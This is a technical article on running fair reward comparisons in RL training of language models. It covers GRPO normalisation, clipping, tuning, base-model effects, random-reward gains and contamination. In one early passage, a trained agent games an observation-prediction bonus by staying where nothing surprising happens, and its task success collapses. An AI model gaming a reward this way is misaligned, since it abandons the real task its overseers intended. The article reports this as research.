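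Capping a bonus doesn't always limit its effect on the update. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a small model with a reward of +1 for rollouts that matched the most common answer in their group and −1 for the rest. They then adjusted the reward of the matching rollouts by at most 0.05, based on signals such as the model's confidence in its token predictions. When rollouts disagree, an adjustment this small can't raise a minority answer's reward above the majority's. When they all agree, the adjustment is the only difference between their rewards and has its full effect on the update. Random scores used in place of confidence scores would also have their full effect, so a control arm that uses them isn't equivalent to training without the adjustment.

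*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage the effect can do. Wang trained language models to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulator, with 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step, the model also received an extra reward of 0.1 times the change in its accuracy at predicting what it would observe next, so these rewards could never total more than 0.1 in one attempt. A model with 4 billion parameters still ended at 1% success, compared with 49.5% without the extra reward. It predicted its observations perfectly, which an agent can do by staying where nothing surprising happens. Runs with factors of 0.03 and 0.01 also collapsed.

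When Wang kept the prediction reward and dropped only the division by the standard deviation, the model reached 51.6%. Keeping the division but leaving out groups where every attempt failed gave 39.6%. Replacing the prediction reward with random numbers of the same spread gave 23.4%, so amplified noise hurts even when the model can't exploit it. Most of these variants had a single training run, which makes gaps of a few points meaningless. The collapse is well established, because it occurred in all eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the ordinary division, across three model sizes.

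The training framework's default made the amplification worse by computing the mean and standard deviation over every step of the four attempts, up to 200 values, instead of over the four totals. The largest possible advantage is 1.5 with 4 values and about 14 with 200, and Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9. Two teams that both report "GRPO with groups of four" could therefore be running quite different algorithms.

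The best choice depends on the reward, so dropping the division everywhere isn't an obvious solution. For correctness rewards, the choice seems to matter little. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral, compared dividing by the standard deviation within each group, normalising over a larger batch and not normalising, and found no significant difference. Khatri and colleagues found the same in a similar comparison. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Yin and colleagues give a reason to keep the division. It acts as a separate step size for each prompt, and they prove that this speeds up convergence under a simplifying assumption.

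Learned reward models are a different case because their scores are noisy. If such a model gives four equally good poems scores of 2.11, 2.10, 2.10 and 2.09, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns differences of 0.01 into advantages of +1.41 and −1.41. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing this division improved both the quality and variety of answers when training with a learned reward. A team that replaces a correctness reward with a learned one and keeps the division may therefore be measuring how badly the new reward suits the old advantage formula.

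### Settings to hold fixed

A comparison of rewards should keep the following settings the same, or report every exception.

| Setting | What a difference can do |
|---|---|
| Training problems and their order | Changes how many groups contain both right and wrong answers |
| Prompt template | Can change the score before training starts |
| Verifier | Changes which answers count as correct |
| Length limit | Cuts off more or fewer answers before they reach a result |
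| Rollouts per prompt and batch size | Changes the advantages and the noise in each update |
| Advantage formula and averaging of the loss | Changes the weight of hard prompts and long answers |
| Clipping | Changes how far one batch can move a token's probability |
| KL penalty | Changes how strongly training holds the model near its starting point |
| Optimiser and learning rate | Changes the size of every update |
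| Numerical precision | Changes the errors in the computed probabilities |
| Software version | Can change any of the above through its defaults |

If the new reward replaces the verifier, for example with a judge model, the two arms can't use the same verifier during training. The final test should still use one verifier for both.

Clipping limits how much the algorithm learns from one batch of rollouts. With an upper limit of 0.2, an update stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value when the model generated the rollout. A probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012, and one of 0.5 to 0.6. In Khatri and colleagues' tests of a GRPO-style algorithm called DAPO, this limit affected the performance ceiling as well as the speed of learning. Raising the limit helped up to a point and then hurt.

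Numerical precision had one of the largest effects in the same study, though it seems unrelated to the reward. Training usually uses one program to generate rollouts and another to compute updates. Their arithmetic differs slightly, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The algorithm divides one probability by the other to measure how far the model has changed. If the updating program computes 0.0100 and the generating program 0.0095, the ratio is 1.05 even when the weights are identical, which uses up a quarter of the room under a clipping limit of 1.2. Khatri and colleagues reduced the mismatch by computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs, and this raised the asymptote of their early recipe by 0.09. A team that adopted a new reward and updated its software at the same time could easily credit the reward with a gain of that size.

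### Results that hold only under some settings

In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues investigated why papers recommend opposite settings. They implemented common techniques in one software framework and varied them one at a time. They started from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using two versions of each: one with only pretraining, and one with further training, which they call aligned. They trained on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard maths problems, with 128 prompts per batch and 8 rollouts per prompt, and tested on six maths benchmarks.

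Most techniques helped in some of these conditions and not in others. On easy problems, training went better without dividing by the standard deviation. The model soon answered nearly everything correctly, so the standard deviation became tiny and dividing by it produced huge updates. On hard problems, the choice made little difference. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.20 to 0.28 helped the aligned models, but it did little for the pretrained-only models and sometimes lowered their scores. Those models reached the limit for only about 0.3% of tokens, so raising it could change little. Among the aligned models, the best limit was 0.32, the highest value tested, for the smaller model and 0.28 for the larger one.

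Their result on reward scale is harder to accept. When they normalised advantages over the whole batch, training often collapsed with rewards of 1 and 0 but worked well with rewards of +1 and −1. Their formula subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, so the two scales should produce identical advantages. If 30% of a batch is correct, a correct answer gets (1 − 0.3) / 0.458 = +1.53 on the first scale and (1 + 0.4) / 0.917 = +1.53 on the second. Either the code included a step that the formula omits, or the runs differed for some other reason, possibly chance. The published configuration lists only one training seed.

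This makes the individual recommendations less reliable than the general finding that the same technique can help in one setting and do nothing in another. Likewise, when a reward comparison uses one model and one set of problems, only further runs can show whether its result extends to other models or problems.

### Identical settings or equal tuning?

Keeping all settings identical removes confounds, but it doesn't guarantee that the settings suit both rewards equally well. Suppose that a team tries two learning rates:

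| Learning rate | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 47% | 45% |
| 0.000003 | 44% | 49% |

At the lower rate A leads by 2 points, and at the higher rate B leads by 5. Both comparisons are internally fair. A team that can choose its learning rate would rather know how the rewards compare when each has the rate that suits it, and here B leads by 2 points, 49% to 47%. In general:

> effect after tuning = best expected score with B − best expected score with A, each over the same range of settings

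How to interpret a result depends on where the shared settings came from. Many papers take them from an established recipe that was developed with the old reward, so the settings probably favour the old reward. If the new reward still wins, that is good evidence for it, but if it loses, the settings may be the cause. The comparison favours the new reward when a team spends weeks adjusting its own method and then runs the old reward once with the resulting settings, even though all settings are identical.

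Researchers raised such concerns well before language models became a main application of reinforcement learning. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues examined how implementation details affect PPO and a related algorithm. The most extensive recent evidence comes from Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They studied ten algorithms that learn from fixed recordings of behaviour in tasks such as robot control and Atari games, but didn't study language models. For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, they tried about 200 combinations of settings.

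Tuning changed the ranking of the algorithms. Across 49 datasets, the algorithm BCQ did better than IQL when both used published or recommended settings, but IQL did better after tuning. Simple imitation of the recorded behaviour, which often ranks near the bottom in earlier comparisons, finished closer to the middle on the control tasks. Most of the improvement in the best score on those tasks came within the first 25 to 50 trials. The ranking took longer to approach its order after the full search, so a team can find good settings for every method and still not know which is best.

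In 92% of the pairs, scores varied more between settings than between training seeds, so extra seeds would not have corrected a poor choice of settings. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two varied about equally. Teams that train language models usually start from a recipe that already works, so they are probably closer to this second case, and tuning may matter less for them than the 92% suggests.

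Language-model teams lack the compute to run 25 tuning trials per arm. Khatri and colleagues spent up to 4,000 GPU-hours on each of their first experiments, so 25 trials of that size would take 100,000 GPU-hours per arm, as much as their longest run. It is more realistic to tune only the settings whose best values are most likely to depend on the reward, such as the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the advantage formula. Both arms should get the same number of trials. The team should choose between settings on validation problems and then repeat the chosen runs with new seeds, because picking the best trial inflates a score just as picking the best checkpoint does.

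The size of a bonus is also a setting. If a team tries five sizes for its format bonus but runs the plain correctness reward only once, the bonus design gets five chances at a good result. The plain reward should get five runs too, for example with different learning rates.

### Adding a component or removing one

New rewards often arrive together with other changes, and there are two common ways to work out what each part contributes. An add-one experiment adds a single component to a plain recipe, while a leave-one-out experiment removes one from the full recipe. Khatri and colleagues did both and got different results. Higher precision helped the early recipe a great deal, but removing it from the finished recipe made little difference for the same 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing DAPO's loss (the quantity each update reduces) with the CISPO loss raised the performance ceiling considerably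 in the early recipe, but switching back to DAPO in the finished one mainly slowed learning.

One possible explanation is that components overlap. Suppose a plain recipe scores 50%, either of two fixes raises it to 58%, and both together raise it to 59%. Adding the first fix to the plain recipe gains 8 points, but removing it from the full recipe loses only 1, because the second fix still prevents most of the problem. Higher precision and CISPO may overlap in this way. Khatri and colleagues attribute the large benefit of precision in GRPO-style losses to numerical instability, and found CISPO much less sensitive to the clipping limit. Higher precision is still useful, since removing it hurt a larger model, Llama-4 Scout.

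Components can also depend on each other. If two changes don't help alone but add 8 points together, an add-one experiment will show no effect for either, while a leave-one-out experiment will show an 8-point effect for each. Training length could also explain some disagreement. Most of Khatri and colleagues' add-one runs lasted up to 4,000 GPU-hours and their leave-one-out runs lasted 16,000, so the two sets of experiments differed in length as well as in the surrounding recipe.

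This limits what they can conclude from their one test of a different reward. Their finished recipe controls length by interrupting long answers with a phrase telling the model to conclude. In one leave-one-out run, they replaced the interruptions with a length penalty on correct answers. The penalty grew from 0 at 12,000 tokens to 1 at 14,000, and performance did not improve. It might still help a plain recipe with no other length control.

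Running all four combinations of two changes avoids having to choose a starting point. Wang's experiments include such a set for the prediction reward and the division by the standard deviation:

| | Without prediction reward | With prediction reward |
|---|---|---|
| With division | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| Without division | 52.6% | 51.6% |

The prediction reward lowers success by 48.5 points in the first row and by 1 point in the second, where the difference is well within chance. The models in the right-hand column also had to write out their predictions, so the columns differ in their prompts. On a larger test of 140 tasks, dropping the division without adding any reward raised success from 42.9% to 57.9% in a pair of runs with the same seed. A comparison of only the top-left and bottom-right cells on that test could have led Wang to attribute the gain from changing the formula to the prediction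 reward, even if that reward contributed nothing.

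## How far does the result depend on the base model?

Two training runs can share every setting and still give a misleading comparison if they start from different models. Suppose a team applies reward A to a model straight after pretraining and reward B to a copy that it has also fine-tuned on worked solutions. The final difference in test scores then combines the effects of the reward and the fine-tuning, and the team can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

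Models with equal starting scores can respond very differently to the same training, so subtracting each model's starting score doesn't correct for a difference in base model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from different stages in the making of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and trained them on newly generated school-level arithmetic. Two checkpoints each solved 3.5% of the test problems before this training. With the same reward for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. Both arms of a comparison therefore need to start from the same checkpoint.

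Sharing a checkpoint makes the comparison fair, but the result then holds only for that checkpoint. Suppose the team in the running example repeats its experiment with a second model:

| | Reward A | Reward B | Effect of switching to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 47% | 49% | +2 points |
| Second model | 41% | 38% | −3 points |

Statisticians say that model and reward interact when the effect of switching rewards differs between models. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two effects:

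> interaction = (B − A on the first model) − (B − A on the second model) = 2 − (−3) = 5 points

An interaction can change the size of B's lead without reversing the ranking. If B led by 6 points on the second model, the interaction would be −4 points and B would still be better on both. In the table the ranking does reverse, so the average effect of −0.5 points describes neither model. A team that had only the first model would correctly recommend B for it, while a team that had only the second would correctly recommend A.

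### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on this problem. The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-specialised model from Alibaba, for 300 steps on a standard collection of maths problems, with 64 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. The arms differed only in the reward, which was always 1 or 0. The gains below are in percentage points on MATH-500, where the model scored 49.4% before training.

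| Arm | A rollout scores 1 if | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| True | its answer is correct | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | it agrees with the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | it agrees with a majority answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains a box with something in it, where the final answer belongs | +13.8 |

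Rewards assigned by coin toss, which carry no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from true rewards. A 20-point rise from a new reward on this model would therefore not be evidence that the reward was any good.

These figures come from the June 2025 version, and the February 2026 revision keeps the 29.1 and the 21.4. In a May 2025 Interconnects post, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, co-author Nathan Lambert gave 24.6 points for true rewards, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who dispute the starting score, quote a version with 28.8 for true rewards. Format rewards were ahead of random rewards in May but behind them in June. The order also reversed during training in the June version, where format led at step 150, with 71.4% against 65.0%, but was 7.6 points behind at step 300. Small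 differences between the weaker rewards therefore mean little, but the large gain from random rewards appears in every version.

Shao and colleagues then used the same training on a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, which also improved under every reward, and on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained from all the rewards except the random one, which worked less reliably. The two OLMo-2 models gained substantially only from true rewards and stayed roughly flat under the incorrect, format and random ones. The Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under those three. Models within a family behaved alike, which Shao and colleagues attributed to similar pretraining data.

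The same pattern appeared in two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the majority answer on unlabelled test problems and one that trains on a single example. Both improved Qwen models as much as true rewards did but, with few exceptions, did not improve other models. Much of the research on RLVR at the time used only Qwen models, so other published gains may also be specific to them.

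### Habits that training amplifies

Shao and colleagues found that, before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model couldn't run code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score, since 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

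If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the score by 10 points, to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%. That is about half the random arm's gain. The estimate is rough because the model may choose code for problems that suit code.

Interventions give better evidence than this correlation. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B open every answer with a sentence announcing a solution in Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Shao and colleagues also found that the effect of changing a reward depended on the model. When they gave the format reward only to answers that did not contain the word "python", it stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also tested a fine-tuned OLMo-2 model that wrote code in 98% of its answers and was correct less often with code (21.0%) than without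 it (40.0%). The plain format reward lowered that model's score, while the version that excluded Python raised it by 8.9 points.

Code can't be the whole explanation, however. When Shao and colleagues added the same condition to the reward for incorrect answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained as much on MATH-500 as it had without the condition. They suggest that training also encourages other useful behaviors, such as less repetition.

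It is less clear why random rewards should strengthen any habit. The advantage of every answer is zero on average, so updates that raise its probability and updates that lower it should cancel out. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's probability passes an upper limit, the algorithm ignores updates that would raise it further but still applies those that would lower it. An unlikely token soon reaches the limit. But if the limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so its increases are never clipped. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely, and in this model those tokens are often part of Python code.

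To test the idea, they turned clipping off in three ways. Random rewards added about 21 points with clipping and gave no reliable gain without it over 650 steps. Two of the three ways changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch of rollouts. Those runs made an eighth as many updates, so clipping was not the only difference. The third way removed clipping from the loss, but its runs varied widely, and some reached high scores by chance.

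Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the test in different software and got nearly the opposite result. Their unclipped runs often improved, and some clipped runs declined. If models improve without clipping, clipping can't be necessary for the gain. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that, at their settings, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because, with random rewards, the ordinary part is noise that mostly cancels over many updates, while even a small bias from clipping adds up.

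### Memorised test problems

MATH-500 dates from before Qwen2.5, and its problems circulate online with their solutions. If the model saw them in pretraining, training on any reward might just make it better at recalling the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models the first part of each problem and checking whether they could write the rest word for word. One problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only its opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and then solved it.

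| Problems completed exactly from their first 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It can hardly have worked out these answers from questions missing 40% of their text. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the model, its score on truncated problems was 2.0%.

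This test shows that the model saw much of MATH-500, but not that recall caused the gain from random rewards. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 provide a partial check because they are similar competitions and only the 2024 one is older than the model. In *Spurious Rewards*, random, incorrect and format rewards each raised the AIME 2024 score by about 10 points, while true rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, true rewards still did clearly better than the others, whose effects ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. This pattern is consistent with contamination, although each competition has only 30 problems.

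Wu and colleagues made a stricter check with problems that no model could have seen. Their generator writes random arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps. Because the answers often have many decimals, an all-or-nothing reward would almost never pay out, so their true reward gives credit for coming close:

> reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(error / size of the right answer, 1)

If the right answer is 8,586, an output of 8,586.4 has an error of 0.4 and earns a reward of about 0.8. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others. With true rewards, it improved steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and with inverted rewards, performance collapsed.

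Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. But their experiment changes both contamination and the type of problem. It replaces competition problems with long calculations in both training and testing, and a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for long calculations.

Other uncontaminated tasks give a different result. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used logic puzzles based on made-up operations. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any of the truncated problems. Training with random rewards still raised Qwen from 27.2% to 53.6% and the instruction-tuned Llama from 60.4% to 69.2%. A format reward alone gave Llama 8.4 of those 8.8 points, so most of its gain may have come from learning to present answers properly. The format reward gave Qwen only 10.0 of its 26.4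 points. On most of the other logic tasks, where both models had low pass@k before training, random rewards had little effect or hurt performance. *Mirage or Method?* therefore attributes the gains to how well the model could already do the task.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorisation inside the model. During training on incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave increasing probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but less to the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues traced the recovered answers to a few middle layers by copying activations from the trained model into the untrained one. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons there raised or lowered the score on contaminated problems.

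This is good evidence that training changed how the model retrieves answers to MATH-500. It is weaker evidence of how much of the gain is recall, because Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked. They also classified a second benchmark, MinervaMath, as contaminated because its scores rose sharply. But when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MinervaMath problem, it could complete only 1 of the 272. Either that test misses some kinds of contamination or something other than recall raised the scores.

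A check for contamination could miss near copies of benchmark questions. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories. In Interconnects, Lambert suggests that Alibaba trained the model on copies of benchmark questions with altered numbers, which would teach it the type of problem but not the exact answer.

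### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that already solve most of the training problems. They compare what the correct rollouts in a group would receive under true rewards with what they receive under coin tosses. In a group of G rollouts with c correct ones, the average loss, before dividing by the standard deviation, is

> average loss = c × (G − c) / G

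With 16 rollouts, the average loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models lose less, but the formula is symmetric, so a weak model with 2 correct rollouts also loses 1.75. They add that a strong model's losses come less from rewarding wrong answers and more from failing to reward right ones. Neither point explains a gain, because the average loss equals everything that true rewards would have given the correct rollouts, which leaves them with an average push of zero.

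Their experiments are more informative than the formula. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before its training broke down at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, even though it may have seen the test problems too, so contamination isn't enough to produce a large gain. The experiments don't show that a model can gain without contamination, because the Llama model's base and teacher had both seen MATH-500 problems. The two teams also got different results for the smaller Qwen model, which did improve in *Spurious Rewards*, though only after about 100 steps.

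The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on old AIME problems instead of easier ones, its accuracy fluctuated without improving. Two stronger models did improve at first on the same problems. Whether a base model counts as strong therefore depends on the problems it is trained on.

### Identical rollouts, different outcomes

A stronger model produces more correct rollouts, so its training data differ from a weaker model's. To remove this difference, Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same rollouts. One came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. The other had been trained on a further 5 billion tokens of selected, more task-focused text, an increase of 0.13%. The researchers saved a set of rollouts from each checkpoint, attached random rewards and trained each checkpoint on both sets, with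 16 runs per combination.

| Rollouts from | Model trained | Score before | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of rollouts. In the second row, however, one run accounts for nearly all of the mean gain. The 16 final scores average 18.0%, but without the run that reached 80%, the average is 13.9%, barely above the starting score. The result in the last row depends less on a single run, since the mean gain is still about 11.7 points without the best one. The answers and rewards in that row were the same for both models, so the number of correct rollouts can't explain why one learned more.

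When the models generated their own rollouts during training, as they normally would, random rewards added 4.3 points on average to the earlier checkpoint and 26.8 to the later one. Four of the eight runs from the later checkpoint reached 59% or more. But the mean change varied erratically across twelve checkpoints from this second phase of training, ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding 10 points at only three. This variation may explain why Shao and colleagues saw no such gain on the finished OLMo-2. It also makes "OLMo-2 7B" too vague a description of a base model.

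The arithmetic problems were new, so the models can't have been recalling the answers, although the later checkpoint may have read many similar problems. Mao and colleagues also trained a checkpoint on prompts whose questions were strings of random tokens. When the prompts included an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from meaningless questions, so these gains probably came from using existing skills more reliably. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned only a better way of producing answers.

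### What remains disputed

Several teams have reproduced the rise on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues (2025) in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, treats the cause as an open question because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

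The explanations are also compatible with one another. A model that has seen many similar problems will be stronger on them, will have habits that suit them and may remember some answers. The evidence rules out only simple versions of the explanations. Clipping isn't necessary, since runs can improve without it. Memorised answers can't explain gains on new problems. Identical rollouts have also led to different outcomes, which the share of correct rollouts can't explain. Nobody has established how much each factor contributed to the 21.4 points.

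When two rewards are compared on the same base model, both arms share that model's contamination and habits, so neither confounds the comparison. They still affect what the comparison measures. On a contaminated test, the winner may be the reward that better brings out remembered answers, and that advantage won't carry over to new problems.

### Designing a comparison across models

A broader design trains every model with every reward. *Mirage or Method?* did this with two models, and these are its scores on MATH-500:

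| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 32.5% |
| True reward | 71.0% | 38.6% |
| Random reward | 57.5% | 26.8% |
| Format reward | 55.3% | 31.5% |

Random rewards raise Qwen's score by 16.7 points from its starting value and lower Llama's by 5.7. True rewards beat random ones by similar margins on both models, 13.5 points on Qwen and 11.8 on Llama, so the interaction between reward and model is only 1.7 points. The apparent contradiction between the models comes mostly from changes shared by all runs that start from the same model, and comparing the rewards directly removes it. Random rewards beat format rewards by 2.2 points on Qwen but trail them by 4.7 on Llama, an interaction of 6.9 points. The 2.2-point lead could easily be chance.

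The random-reward arm is a control that measures how much the score changes when the model goes through the whole training procedure with rewards that carry no information about which answers are correct. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including such arms as a routine diagnostic. In the June version, true rewards raised the score by 29.1 points and random rewards by 21.4, so only the 7.7-point difference depends on the reward carrying information. The comparison with reward A is still needed, because random rewards can damage a model, as they did Llama, and a new reward may beat them just by doing less harm.

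The result also depends on how the control assigns its rewards. If it tosses a fair coin for each of 16 rollouts, practically every group has mixed rewards and produces an update. Under true rewards, groups that are all right or all wrong produce no update, so the control trains on more problems than the arm it is meant to match. The control can instead shuffle the true rewards among the rollouts of each group, which keeps the number of updates and the size of the advantages comparable, at least early in training. However, the shuffled rewards still carry some information, because the control trains only on problems that the model sometimes solves. It therefore helps to report which version was used.

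Any random-reward control also loses its purpose if researchers use test scores to pick its best run or step, because that choice depends on the correct answers that the reward left out. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about correctness, but their proof holds only if no training decision depends on the verifier. The fair measure in their table is therefore the mean gains, not the 80%.

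Testing a result on models from different families is a better check than testing it on several sizes of one family, since related models tend to behave alike. It also helps to choose models that still have room to improve. Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with reinforcement learning hardly changed under almost any reward, so a comparison on such a model may show no difference between two rewards that have very different effects on other models.

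At least one test should be newer than every base model in the comparison. AIME 2025 is new enough for Qwen2.5, but not for a model whose training data run into 2026. Freshly generated problems are always new enough, but they cover a narrower range of mathematics. The truncated-problem test is an easy way to screen older benchmarks because it needs no training, but a low completion rate doesn't prove that a benchmark was absent from the training data.

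The full design takes more compute than a single comparison, but not a prohibitive amount at this scale. Each run in *Spurious Rewards* took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. Testing reward A, reward B and a random control on three model families would take nine runs, or about 1,700 GPU-hours, before any repeats. A team without that much compute can still report a useful result from one model if it names the checkpoint and limits its claim to that checkpoint.

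## Was the model measured properly before training?

Even when a paper names the exact checkpoint, the score it reports for that checkpoint before training can be wrong. Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured 51.0% with the same weights and problems. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured 64.3% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, which tested many published models under common conditions. If the starting score is 15 points too low and the trained score is right, the paper overstates the gain by 15 points.

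### How a starting score comes out too low

A typical maths test looks for the final answer in a fixed place, usually a LaTeX box, and marks the answer wrong if the box is missing. Models fresh from pretraining often forget the box. Training soon teaches them to use it if only boxed answers earn a reward, and the score then rises even if the model solves no more problems than before. Formatting alone could produce every score in the running example:

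| | Problems solved | Answers in a box | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| After training with A | 50% | 94% | 47% |
| After training with B | 50% | 98% | 49% |

Each score is the product of the other two figures, assuming the model is as likely to box a wrong answer as a right one. A test program that could also find unboxed answers would give all three models a score of 50%.

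The prompt also affects a model's score. In fine-tuning data, each question is usually wrapped in fixed markup called a chat template. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that fine-tuned models do worse without this template, whereas base models like Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. Testing a base model and a fine-tuned model with the same prompt can therefore put either at a disadvantage.

A short length limit can also lower the score. The published evaluations that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. They also differed in temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed some models' average scores by up to 15 points.

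The number format of the saved weights can change a model's starting score. Wang and colleagues noticed that their training software saved models with 32-bit numbers, while the downloaded models used 16-bit numbers. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36.0% on MATH-500 as downloaded and 39.6% when saved by the software. They used 36.0% as the starting score even though the trained models were saved in 32-bit, so up to 3.6 points of the gain may come from the format rather than training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was only 1 point.

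### The dispute over 49.4%

In a 2025 post, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers. They compared each paper's starting scores with Alibaba's official figures or with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues (Prabhu is an author of both critiques). Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores than these. In several cases, even the trained model scored below the comparison figure for the untrained one.

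Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the models, so they had to guess the causes from the settings each paper described. Some of the official figures also came from prompts with a few worked examples, which the trained models did not always get. They concede that this comparison is not entirely fair, but argue that if training has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a few examples in its prompt.

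Their best-known case is *Spurious Rewards*. The last column of this table keeps the trained scores and replaces the starting score of 49.4% with 64.3%:

| Reward | Score after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

A commenter objected that this calculation mixes results from two evaluations. A better test might also raise the trained scores. If it added 14.9 points to every model, the model trained on random rewards would score 85.7% and its gain would still be 21.4 points. Chandak and colleagues replied that re-testing everything in one setup would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They agreed with the commenter's milder conclusion that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, though this does not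 show that the claims were false.

The appendix of *Spurious Rewards* has better evidence on this question. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five prompts and recorded how often their program could extract an answer:

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Answers extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
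| From Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

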